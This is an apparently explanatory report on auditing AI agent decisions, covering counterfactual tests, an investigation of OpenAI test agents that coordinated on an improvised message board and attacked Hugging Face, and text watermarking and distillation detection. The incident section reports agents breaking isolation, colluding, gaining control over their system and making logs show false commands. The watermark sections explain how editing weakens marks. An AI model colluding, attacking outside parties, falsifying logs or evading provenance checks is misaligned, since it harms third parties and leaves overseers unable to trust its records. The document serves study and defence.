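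Tests that need fewer runs cover only some of the possibilities. With twenty documents, the auditor could remove each of the 190 pairs in turn, but this won't reveal three documents that each contain the same decisive warning, because at least one always remains. The auditor could also remove everything and restore one document at a time, which takes 21 conditions and finds any document that is enough by itself to cause the decision. But suppose the agent refuses if it sees two financial warnings, A and B, or two delivery warnings, C and D. Removing any one document leaves a complete pair, and restoring any one is not enough to cause a refusal. The auditor would miss all four documents by testing them one at a time, but could detect their influence by removing one from each pair together.

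A more practical approach is to group the documents by content. The auditor can put all documents that make the same claim into one group and remove them together. NeuroTaint's similarity checks would be useful for this, since a false match only adds an unnecessary document to the group.

The auditor also needs to know where the second warning came from. If the credit agency copied it from the manufacturer's web page, the credit report is an effect of the note, and a fair test of the note's influence would remove both documents. If the agency reached its conclusion independently, the supplier would probably have lost the contract without the note, and the auditor should report that either document was enough. The reruns give identical results in both cases, so the auditor needs a lineage record to tell them apart.

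### Following messages between OpenAI's agents

Investigators faced these problems on a much larger scale after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they had improvised, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

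OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 27 June led staff to find an earlier message board, but they decided that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, the people in charge of incident response still did not see why the messages mattered. OpenAI detected suspicious activity again on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and connected the two on 20 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they had already been revoked.

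OpenAI then invited two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The three took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details from the report.

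The investigators had two main records. The first was a copy of the board, where the agents had written messages as folder names in a shared software repository and split long files over hundreds or thousands of entries. The copy contained about 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long.

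Matching these records let the investigators trace a message to the agent that wrote it and to agents that read it. They could then examine what a reader did next and what reasons it gave.

The spread of personal mailboxes shows why this was necessary. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. A second agent created one about five hours later. The investigators believe the second agent had the idea independently, because its reasoning described the mailbox as a new convention, although the order of events suggests copying. The first clear case of copying came later, when an agent inspected another's mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention. The transcript recorded the inspection, so the evidence doesn't depend only on the agent's own explanation.

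The investigators also traced instructions from agent to agent. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments directly or indirectly from one coordinating agent. This shows how far the coordinator's instructions spread, but not how many agents would have acted differently without them.

### Checking how much of the record was missing

During their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. To see how much of the activity these covered, they drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators found the matching action for only three of these. OpenAI later found six with a more detailed search. The transcripts therefore covered only a minority of the activity.

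OpenAI responded with a larger set of transcripts, and the investigators repeated the test. They concluded that the agents in the new set had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, the set contained slightly more than 90 per cent of the activity itself. Other auditors could use the same method whenever they have two records of the same events. For example, the manufacturer could draw random entries from its supplier database and check whether the agent's logs show who wrote them.

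The order of events was harder to recover. The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Some errors remained. One event appeared to happen before the board existed, and the investigators concluded that its estimated time or their interpretation of it was probably wrong. Such errors make it riskier to use the order of events to rule out influence.

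### What the logs could not establish

Some messages were not on the board, because agents also communicated through other parts of the repository and through outside services. The investigators believe that these channels carried only a small share of the traffic. They also couldn't rule out that agents had altered the board, because by 19 July agents had gained enough control over the system to make deletion feasible, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July.

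The transcripts also had gaps, because agents' working environments sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the recent part of the transcript but left the agent's messages on the board, so a message could survive without any record of who wrote it.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, an agent had also made the log show a command or result that differed from the real one. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more careful deception would have been harder to detect. Tools such as NeuroTaint start from the recorded tool calls, so any false entries would carry over into the graphs they build. A second log would help only if the agent has no access to it.

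Another weakness was that the transcripts contained too much text for the investigators to read themselves, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as omitting a large amount of data from a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. The investigators found no deliberate deception in the analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed it.

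Nobody could run the counterfactual test on the main model either. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted this research model, which was behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and neither the investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could use it. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack grew, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. That strongly suggests that the board influenced them, but nobody could rerun them without the board to check. Reruns would also have faced the redundancy problem, because agents repeated each other's findings and reposted them.

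The logs also do not show whether earlier messages had influenced the agents through training. Agents had been using similar boards in training runs since May. OpenAI erased the existing messages on 6 July by switching to a new copy of the repository, but a new board appeared two days later. OpenAI states that the research model was trained while an earlier board existed. The model may have learned to use message boards then, or its agents may have worked out the idea again from the tools they had. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and a transcript of a July run does not record what the model had learned in May.

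## Watermarks in generated text

When a crawler copies the risk note from the manufacturer's web page, it leaves behind the logs and lineage records but copies any *watermark*, which is a pattern in the words themselves. Readers can't see the pattern, but someone with the right secret key can test for it. If the model that wrote the note used a watermark, its developer can test the crawled copy before training the successor on it.

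### How a key chooses between words

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software then picks one at random. Suppose the model has written "may run short of cash by" and gives "spring" a probability of 60 per cent and "April" 40 per cent. Ordinary software uses a random number to choose between them. Watermarking software instead calculates the number from a secret key and the last few tokens. The same key and tokens always give the same number, but the numbers look random to anyone without the key.

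A detector tests a text by repeating the calculation at each position and checking whether the words agree with the key more often than chance would explain. It needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares watermarking to a board game in which players use successive digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game feels the same to the players, but someone who knows the digits could later recognise the sequence from a list of the moves.

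### Green lists and the z-score

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced a simple scheme of this kind in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each new token, the scheme uses the key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share γ of the vocabulary.

A strict version of the scheme allows only green tokens. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) points out that this can damage the text when the model has few good options. The softer version adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green token before the software turns the scores into probabilities. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the only candidates are "spring", which is green, and "April", which is red, and the two were equally likely, the bonus raises the probability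 of "spring" to 88 per cent. If "April" had a probability of 99 per cent, the bonus lowers it only to 93 per cent, so the model still usually picks a red word that is much more likely than the alternatives.

The detector counts the green tokens, *G*, in a text of *T* tokens and calculates how far the count is above the expected number, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Take a 200-token text and a green list with half the vocabulary. An unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. If this one contains 140, then

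z = (140 − 100) / 7.07 = 5.66

Only about one unmarked text in 130 million would score that high.

Now suppose an employee replaces the second half of the text with her own words. The first half still has about 70 green tokens, and the new half has about 50, as any unmarked text would. The total is 120, so

z = (120 − 100) / 7.07 = 2.83

About one unmarked text in 400 would score this high. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 would still flag the text, but one with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would not.

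Scattered changes weaken the watermark more than changes in a single block, because each token's list depends on the tokens before it. If the list depends on one preceding token and the employee replaces every second token, none of the original adjacent pairs remains. The expected z-score is then zero, although half the original words remain. If the list depends on three preceding tokens, a token keeps its signal only if it and the three before it are unchanged. Replacing 10 per cent of the tokens at random leaves 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, of the signal, which would lower the original z-score of 5.66 to about 3.7. Replacing 25 per cent leaves 32 per cent of the signal and would lower the score to about 1.8.

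OpenAI found that editing text makes its watermark, textGrain, much harder to detect. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026), the detector found the mark in about 92 per cent of unedited 400-token passages. Replacing 10 per cent of the words with synonyms reduced the detection rate to 66 per cent, and replacing 25 per cent reduced it to 17 per cent.

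### Gumbel-max sampling

Green lists change the model's probabilities, which can make the text worse. Scott Aaronson proposed a way to avoid this in 2022. His scheme, now known as *Gumbel-max*, uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate token *v* a number *R*ᵥ between 0 and 1. If the model gives the token probability *p*ᵥ, the software chooses the token with the largest value of

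Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ)

Suppose "spring" gets the number 0.5 and "April" gets 0.7:

| Token | Probability | Number from the key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 |
| April | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41 |

The scheme picks "April" here, although the model gave "spring" a slightly higher probability. Different preceding words would produce different numbers, and over many such choices the scheme would pick "spring" 60 per cent of the time, which is the probability the model gave it. Researchers call a scheme with this property *distortion-free*.

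The detector doesn't know the probabilities, but it can recompute the number *R*ₜ of each token that appears in the text. It adds up

S = −Σ ln(1 − Rₜ)

Each token in an unmarked text contributes 1 to *S* on average. The marked text tends to contain tokens with high numbers, which contribute more ("April" contributes −ln 0.3, or 1.20). For an unmarked text of *T* tokens, *S* has a mean of *T* and a standard deviation of √*T*. The full distribution of *S* is also known, so a detector can set its false-positive rate without collecting examples of human writing.

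The main drawback is that the key fully determines the text, so the same prompt always produces the same answer, and a repeated phrase can trap the model in a loop. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from Meta that switches at random between two keys, which restores some variety. The detector calculates a score under each key and combines the two scores.

Sander and colleagues also checked whether people could notice the mark. Annotators compared 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages and had no preference in 79 per cent of them. They preferred the marked answer in 643 pairs and the unmarked one in 620. Scores on coding tests were about two points lower with the mark, which the team attributes to small omissions and random variation between runs.

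### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in 2024, keeps some ordinary randomness by holding a tournament for each token. A tournament with three rounds works like this:

1. The software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities. The same word can appear several times, so there might be five copies of "spring" and three of "April".
2. The key and the preceding tokens give each word a value of 0 or 1 for each round.
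3. The candidates compete in pairs. The one with the higher value goes through, and chance decides a tie.
4. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

The detector recomputes the values for the tokens in the text and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text, because words with a value of 1 tend to win. When two different words compete, there is a 75% chance that the winner has a value of 1. When "spring" competes against "spring", the value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the match adds nothing to the signal.

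Sander and colleagues tested SynthID-Text with ten rounds. That many rounds would require drawing 1,024 candidates per token, so the software adjusts the probabilities directly, one round at a time.

SynthID-Text leaves the mark out wherever a short run of preceding tokens repeats an earlier one (Desyatirikov, 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*). This prevents the key from producing the same choice every time the run occurs, but repetitive text carries less signal as a result.

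### Length and uncertainty

In the green-list example, 70 per cent of the marked tokens were green. At that rate the expected z-score is 0.4 × √*T*, so doubling the score takes four times as much text. A 50-token text would score about 2.8, a 200-token text 5.7 and an 800-token text 11.3.

Longer text makes a watermark easier to detect only if the model had more than one plausible token at some of the added positions. If a Gumbel-max text has 200 tokens, each chosen from two equally likely options, its expected detection score is 300. Unmarked text of the same length has an expected score of 200, so the marked text is 7.1 standard deviations above the unmarked mean. If 150 of the positions had only one possible token and the other 50 had two equally likely ones, the expected score falls to 225, or 1.8 standard deviations above that mean, because the 150 predetermined tokens add noise to the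 score but no signal.

Short factual statements carry little of the watermark because they leave the model few choices of words. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Code also has many such positions, although comments leave more freedom. If an employee writes a risk note and asks a model to correct only the punctuation, the mark can exist only in the corrections. A model's translation carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, because the model chooses every word.

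Measurements of textGrain show that detection depends on both the length and the subject of a passage. At a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector found the mark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages and 95 per cent of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology. Search Engine Journal reports much lower rates for mathematics. A 60-word risk note would be much shorter than any passage in these results.

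A detector can identify watermarked text more reliably by concentrating on the positions where the model had a choice. TextSeal's detector uses a second, smaller model to estimate the uncertainty at each position and gives uncertain positions up to ten times the weight of certain ones. In a test by Sander and colleagues, this lowered the typical *p*-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score as high, from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 1.6 million.

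Predictable text is also more vulnerable to editing, and the choice of scheme affects how much. textGrain lets the key remove only a set fraction of the uncertainty at each token, so that answers still vary. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, compare it with Gumbel-max in a mathematical model of very long texts. In a text of *n* tokens, let the share of positions that keep the mark after editing shrink as *n*^(−*p*), and let the model's uncertainty shrink as *n*^(−*q*). Detection is possible if

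textGrain: p + q < 1/2

Gumbel-max: 2p + q < 1

If *q* is 0.4, *p* must be below 0.1 for textGrain and below 0.3 for Gumbel-max. In a 10,000-token text, ignoring constant factors, about 40 per cent of the positions would have to survive for textGrain and about 6 per cent for Gumbel-max. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the difference to the fixed size of textGrain's random-number table, not to the limit on uncertainty. The formulas describe the trend as texts grow longer, so they don't predict how either watermark would perform in a short text.

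### A marked note on a long page

The manufacturer may publish the risk note on a web page with hundreds of sentences written by its own staff. Suppose the 200-token note, with its 140 green tokens, is on a page of 2,000 tokens. The page has 40 more green tokens than expected, the same excess as the note alone, but the standard deviation rises from 7.07 to 22.4. The z-score therefore falls from 5.66 to 1.79, which is too low to distinguish the watermark from normal variation.

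The obvious remedy is to test passages separately, but this creates more chances for a false alarm. TextSeal's method would examine about 160 overlapping windows on this page. If one of them matches the note exactly, its *p*-value is still about 1 in 130 million. Multiplying by 160 to account for the number of windows tested gives about 1 in 800,000, which is strong evidence, even though the test of the whole page found almost nothing.

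Sander and colleagues tried this with marked passages of 400 tokens inserted into unmarked Wikipedia text. A test of the whole document failed to reach a *p*-value of 0.01 once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens. The search by passage still gave *p*-values below 1 in 10,000 at 12,000 tokens, when only 3.3 per cent of the document carried the mark. It also worked in an 8,000-token document when the team split the marked text into three pieces, but did worse with five pieces of about 80 tokens each, because the evidence in each was too weak to justify searching for it. The team used generation settings that make the mark stronger, so text generated with ordinary settings might need longer passages.

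In *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues compared their own watermark with a competitor's, SynthID-Text. They varied the settings of each scheme and measured detection in 400-token answers. They concluded that TextSeal "strictly dominates" SynthID-Text, meaning it was easier to detect at every level of variety in the answers. They used a simple statistical detector for SynthID-Text instead of the trained detector its developers also offer, because the trained one doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate.

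*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, gives a less favourable result. It compared schemes at equal variety in 200-token answers, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. With ordinary generation, the detectors found 89 per cent of the SynthID-Text answers and 81 per cent of the TextSeal answers. The model, text length and settings differed from those in the earlier paper, so both results can be correct, but the claim of strict dominance doesn't hold in general.

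The team also tested the schemes with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them and replaces any it rejects. These replacements can lose the mark. Detection fell to 50 per cent for SynthID-Text and 71 per cent for TextSeal, while the new scheme, TextSeal2, reached 89 per cent. The 89 per cent figure is again a team's result for its own method.

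### Which products use watermarks

By December 2026, several large AI companies had announced text watermarks, partly because Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text in its Claude models. On 3 December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including some that customers reach through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words.

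OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. OpenAI planned to introduce the mark in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex over the following weeks, but only in the EU. Developers elsewhere can turn it on for some models. On 6 November, a TIMEWELL column (2026) could not confirm that the mark had reached individual users, so the absence of a mark in ChatGPT text from that autumn shows little.

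According to InfoQ (2026), Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini and has released open-source code for it. People who run that code choose their own keys, so they can't use it to check text for Gemini's watermark. Meta's researchers have published TextSeal's code in the same way.

The detectors for Claude and OpenAI text were not open to the public. Anthropic was giving access to regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, and to some companies that need to check their own outputs. OpenAI limited its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, although its public tool can check images and audio. A supplier checking whether a model wrote the refusal letter it received would probably not qualify for either text detector.

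Companies have a reason to keep the watermark key secret. According to *DHMark* (2026), a proposal for publicly verifiable marks, publishing the key would let anyone run the test, but it would also let people forge the mark or avoid it. If the key stays secret, though, everyone else has to trust the company's test. A compromise is to build the mark from two keys and publish only one. In TextSeal2, the public key's link to the chosen word is weaker than that of the two keys combined, by a factor of √2. With ten keys the factor would be √10, so giving each outside group its own key would weaken every group's test.

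Testing for a watermark without a key is difficult. In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried it on Claude by asking the model to copy a number and then choose one of four fruits, and checking whether the choice changed with the number. Ten versions of a published test found no mark in Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says is marked. The rule for repeated text may explain this. If the software counts the prompt as text it has already processed, it leaves out the mark just after the copied number, which is where the test checks for it.

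A redesigned test did find an effect. In Fable, the probability of the preferred fruit varied by 0.57 depending on the number, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked. But Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, and it refused more often for some numbers than for others. In a similar test, the probability also varied by 0.59 in an open model without a watermark. Desyatirikov therefore called the result inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. When Anthropic later watermarked the other two Claude models, one of them developed a similar pattern, which makes a watermark the more likely explanation.

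### What a positive test identifies

A positive test means a text probably contains words chosen with a particular key. Anthropic acknowledges that its test cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. The company also states that neither the watermark nor the key contains anything about the user, the organisation or the chat. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026) quotes a similar statement from OpenAI.

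If the successor's developer finds its mark on the manufacturer's page, it learns that one of its models probably had a part in the text, but not which of the model's millions of outputs was involved, or whether the page came from the manufacturer or from a company that copied it. Someone would have to compare the page with stored notes to identify the risk note, and would need a lineage record to learn how the note reached the page.

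The mark is even less useful for tracing the rejected bid. The company's standard refusal letter has no mark because a person wrote it. If the agent writes its own letter with a marked model, the letter carries a mark whether or not the agent read the note. A second model that summarises the note replaces its words and may add a mark with a different key. A watermark can therefore trace an explicit flow only while enough of the original wording survives, and it can't trace an implicit flow at all.

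### Marks that carry a number

A watermark can also encode a message, such as a serial number for each output, and is then called *multi-bit*. Giving each of a million outputs its own number takes 20 bits. The schemes described so far are *zero-bit*, because their detectors can only determine whether the mark is present. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) uses this term for the green-list scheme.

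In principle, the developer could use a different key for each output. The detector would have to try a million keys on every text, and each attempt could produce a false match. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 1 in a million, the rate for each key would have to be 1 in a trillion. In the green-list example, this raises the required z-score from 4.75 to 7.03, and a typical text needs about 310 tokens, instead of 140, to reach it.

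Dividing the tokens among the bits takes less computing. If a bit is 1, the software favours one half of the vocabulary at that bit's positions, and if it is 0, the other half. In a 200-token note with 20 bits, each bit has only 10 tokens. If the model uses the favoured half 70 per cent of the time, a majority count gets each bit right about 90 per cent of the time, but gets all 20 right only about 12 per cent of the time. With 2,000 tokens the detector would almost always read all 20 bits correctly, but few risk notes are that long. Images have more room, so TrustMark can fit 100 bits into a picture.

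A serial number also requires the developer to keep a register that links each number to an output, and anyone who can read the register may be able to find out who requested a text. Someone who finds the note's number on three websites would know that all three have a copy, but not which site copied from which.

### Testing a billion documents

A developer might want to remove watermarked text from a crawl before training a new model. If the crawl contains one billion documents and nearly all are unmarked, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would wrongly flag about a million of them. At a rate of 1 in 1,000,000 it would wrongly flag about 1,000, and at textGrain's 1 per cent target, about 10 million. OpenAI warned in 2024 that using even an accurate detector on large volumes of text "would lead to a large number of total false positives".

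How much these errors matter depends on the number of marked documents. Suppose the detector catches 80 per cent of them at the looser setting and 50 per cent at the stricter one (invented figures):

| Marked documents in the crawl | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 990,000 | 89% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 million | 990 | 99.98% |
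| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 1 million | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 83% |

For filtering, the looser setting may be the better choice in every row. It discards a million unmarked documents, but these are only 0.1 per cent of the developer's data, and the stricter setting leaves many more marked documents in the training set. In the third row, more than 99 per cent of the flags are wrong, so they would be useless to an investigator who wants to show that a particular page contains AI text.

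The stricter rate is also hard to verify. Sander and colleagues ran TextSeal's detector on one million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and false positives were no more common than the theory predicted. But at a rate of 1 in 1,000,000, this test should produce only one false positive on average. Even if it had produced none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000,000. Web pages also contain lists, code and other material for which the false positive rate may differ from that for Wikipedia passages.

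The developer can usually test only for its own marks, because it doesn't have other companies' keys. If ten companies shared their detectors and the developer ran all ten, it would get roughly ten times as many false flags at the same settings. Copies can also add false flags, because a text always gets the same score with the same key. If a legal notice matches the key by chance and 50,000 websites reprint it, the detector may flag all 50,000 copies. The developer can avoid this by removing duplicates before it runs the test.

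## Testing a trained model for traces of watermarked text

No filter catches every marked document, so some AI-written text will probably reach the successor's training set. If that text was watermarked, the successor may pick up a slight preference for the words that the secret key favours, and anyone who holds the key can test the trained model for that preference. Researchers call such a watermark *radioactive*. The term comes from a 2020 paper by Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues, who altered images so that any classifier trained on them would carry a detectable trace. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that text watermarks designed only to identify AI writing have the same effect on language models.

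The test is also useful in disputes over *distillation*, which is training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. A teacher's owner who suspects a rival of distilling it usually can't see the rival's training data but may be able to query the rival's model.

### The test step by step

The obvious test is to have the suspect model write something and run the ordinary watermark detector on it. This usually fails. In the green-list scheme, the key produces a separate list for each short run of preceding tokens, called a *window*, and the lists are unrelated. A student that has learned to prefer "spring" after "cash by" has learned nothing about other windows, so most of its ordinary writing contains no signal. Sander and colleagues therefore return the model to windows that it probably saw in training:

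1. The tester collects text that the teacher wrote with the watermark on. The student's actual training text is best, but similar text also works.
2. The tester feeds this text to the suspect model. At each position the model sees the real preceding words, and the tester records the token that the model considers most likely to come next.
3. The tester scores each prediction with the key, taking the window from the input text. In the green-list scheme, a green token scores 1 and a red one 0.
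4. The tester removes repeated windows and repeated predictions.
5. The tester adds up the scores and calculates a *p*-value, the probability that a model with no connection to the key would score as high.

The suspect model doesn't need to generate text, so a tester can collect a very large number of its predictions. The 2024 experiments scored 225,000 of them, using a green list that held a quarter of the vocabulary. A model with no connection to the key should predict about 56,250 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 205. A count of 57,250 would raise the green share only from 25 to 25.4 per cent, but the chance of such a model reaching a count that high is about 1 in 1.8 million.

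### Marks copied from the prompt

The text in step 2 is itself watermarked, which can skew the test. Suppose the risk note says in both its summary and its conclusion that the supplier may run "short of cash by spring". When the model reaches the second "cash by", it can predict "spring" by copying the earlier phrase. The word is probably green, since the marked teacher chose it, so the prediction earns a point even if the model never trained on marked text.

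To prevent this, the tester scores a window only where it first appears in a text. When the suspect model writes answers to marked prompts, the tester ignores every window that also appears in the prompt. The tester also counts each pair of window and predicted token only once in the whole test, because the same pair always gets the same score and repeats add no independent evidence.

Sander and colleagues checked these rules on models that had not trained on marked text, for which a valid test should give an average *p*-value of 0.5. When they removed only the repeated pairs, the average was 0.053 with full access to the model and below 10⁻³⁰ with access only to its answers. Anyone relying on the second result would have wrongly concluded, with near certainty, that the model had trained on marked text. When they applied all the rules, the averages were 0.46 and 0.42.

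### Full access or outputs alone

Step 2 requires the suspect model's prediction at every position of a text that the tester supplies. This is easy if the owner has published the model, but most commercial chatbots return only finished answers. For those, the tester sends prompts like the ones the teacher received and scores only the answer tokens whose window also appears in the teacher's marked text. In the 2024 experiments, this filter left 600,000 tokens to score out of about 1.5 million. Collecting that many answers would take on the order of 10,000 queries.

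A developer can't use answers alone to test a successor model for traces of watermarked text if the successor's software applies the same key as the earlier model's, because the software would put the mark in the answers whatever the model had learned. The full-access test avoids this problem by recording the model's prediction before the software picks a word.

Sander and colleagues had a version of Meta's Llama 2 write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens in all. They fine-tuned an earlier Llama model on datasets of this size, varying the share of watermarked text and whether the tester had the watermarked texts that the model trained on.

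| Access to the suspect model | Tester has the training texts | Marked share | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Answers only | Yes | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Full | No | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Answers only | No | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

In a distillation dispute, the tester's knowledge is often between these extremes. A company may have stored everything its model wrote for a customer without knowing which parts the customer used for training. With full access and a marked share of 5 per cent, the *p*-value was about 10⁻⁶ when one in a thousand of the stored texts had been used for training, and below 10⁻³⁰ when one in ten had. Records of past outputs can make the test much stronger, even if most of the stored text was not used for training.

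The test might show that the successor learned from a large body of marked text, but the risk note's own contribution would be far too small to detect. Five per cent of the dataset's 14 million tokens is 700,000 tokens, or 3,500 notes of 200 tokens each. A single note would be 0.0014 per cent of that dataset and a far smaller share of a web collection with trillions of tokens.

### Distilling a reasoning model

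The 2026 *TextSeal* paper, which Tom Sander also led, tested three watermarks on a more current kind of training. Sander and colleagues gave 5,000 mathematics problems to a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The teacher produced one set of solutions with each watermark and one set without. The team discarded solutions that were incomplete, repetitive or wrong, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller student model, Qwen2.5-3B, on what remained of each set. They tested the students on GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics, on which Qwen2.5-3B scored 64.5 per cent before fine-tuning.

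| Watermark on the teacher's solutions | Solutions kept | Student's *p*-value | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ | 78.8% |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | 79.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 75.2% |
| None | 2,400 | – | 75.5% |

Each student trained on marked solutions shows a trace of the watermark far beyond chance. These students also did about as well as the one trained on unmarked solutions, or better, so a company could train on marked text without noticing any loss of quality.

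The table does not reliably show which watermark leaves the strongest trace. Gumbel-max had fewer and shorter solutions because it tends to fall into repetitive loops, which the filter removed. When the team gave every student the same amount of data, Gumbel-max left the strongest trace. The team also used uncertainty weighting only for TextSeal, which made its trace easier to detect.

The exact size of the TextSeal result is also uncertain. In a comparison of scoring formulas, the paper reports a *p*-value of 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for a TextSeal student under what appears to be the same test, but the results table gives a different figure. The table also has no *p*-value for the student trained on unmarked solutions, which would have been the most direct check for false alarms. The 2024 study did run such checks on its own students.

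The conditions also favoured detection. The tester fed each student the solutions it had trained on, all of which carried the watermark. The teacher and student came from the same model family, so they probably divided text into tokens similarly. A company investigating a rival would rarely have all these advantages.

### Why a trace remains when the average does not change

All three of these watermarks leave each word's probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. But the teacher's developer uses only one or two keys for millions of texts, so a student can still learn from the watermarks.

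In the earlier Gumbel-max example, the key gave "spring" the number 0.5 and "April" the number 0.7. If these are the only candidates, "April" wins whenever the model gives it a probability above 34 per cent. Now suppose that the same window appears in three different documents:

| Document | Model's probability for "April" | Word chosen with this key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | spring |
| 2 | 40% | April |
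| 3 | 60% | April |

"April" would appear 40 per cent of the time on average without a watermark, but with this key it appears in two documents out of three. Another key might favour "spring", and across many keys "April" would still average 40 per cent, but the student is trained only on texts made with this key. It therefore learns that "April" is more common after this window than the teacher's probabilities imply.

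This also helps explain why Gumbel-max left the strongest trace when the students had equal amounts of data. Gumbel-max always makes the same choice in the same situation. TextSeal switched to its second key for about a tenth of the tokens, and SynthID-Text's tournament is partly random, so their students trained on a less consistent pattern.

### A mark designed for students to learn

Most watermarks aim to make a text easy to identify, and any trace in a student is a side effect. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead designed a mark for students to pick up. Since the teacher's owner does not know which model a rival will train, the method uses a small stand-in, called the *proxy*. The ordinary green-list scheme adds the same bonus to every green token. The new method changes the score of each token *t* in proportion to

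qₜ × (gₜ − L)

Here *q*ₜ is the probability that the proxy gives the token, *g*ₜ is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and *L* is the proxy's total probability for all green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "spring" 50 per cent, "April" 30 per cent and "March" 20 per cent, and only "April" is red. Then *L* is 0.7, and the changes are proportional to +0.15 for "spring", +0.06 for "March" and −0.21 for "April". The largest increase goes to the green word with the highest probability under the proxy.

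The formula estimates how much training on each token would raise the proxy's preference for green tokens in general. An exact calculation would take too much computation, so the method assumes that a change to one token's score does not affect the others. This assumption holds exactly if training adjusts only the proxy's last layer.

The detection test averages the probability of a green token over *n* different windows. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green and the measured average is *g*, a cautious upper limit on the *p*-value is

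p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

With 10,000 windows, half the vocabulary green and an average of 0.52, *p* is e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. If the tester can't see the student's probabilities, it can sample one token after each window and count the green ones. When the two models tokenize text differently, the test uses only the positions where both have a token boundary.

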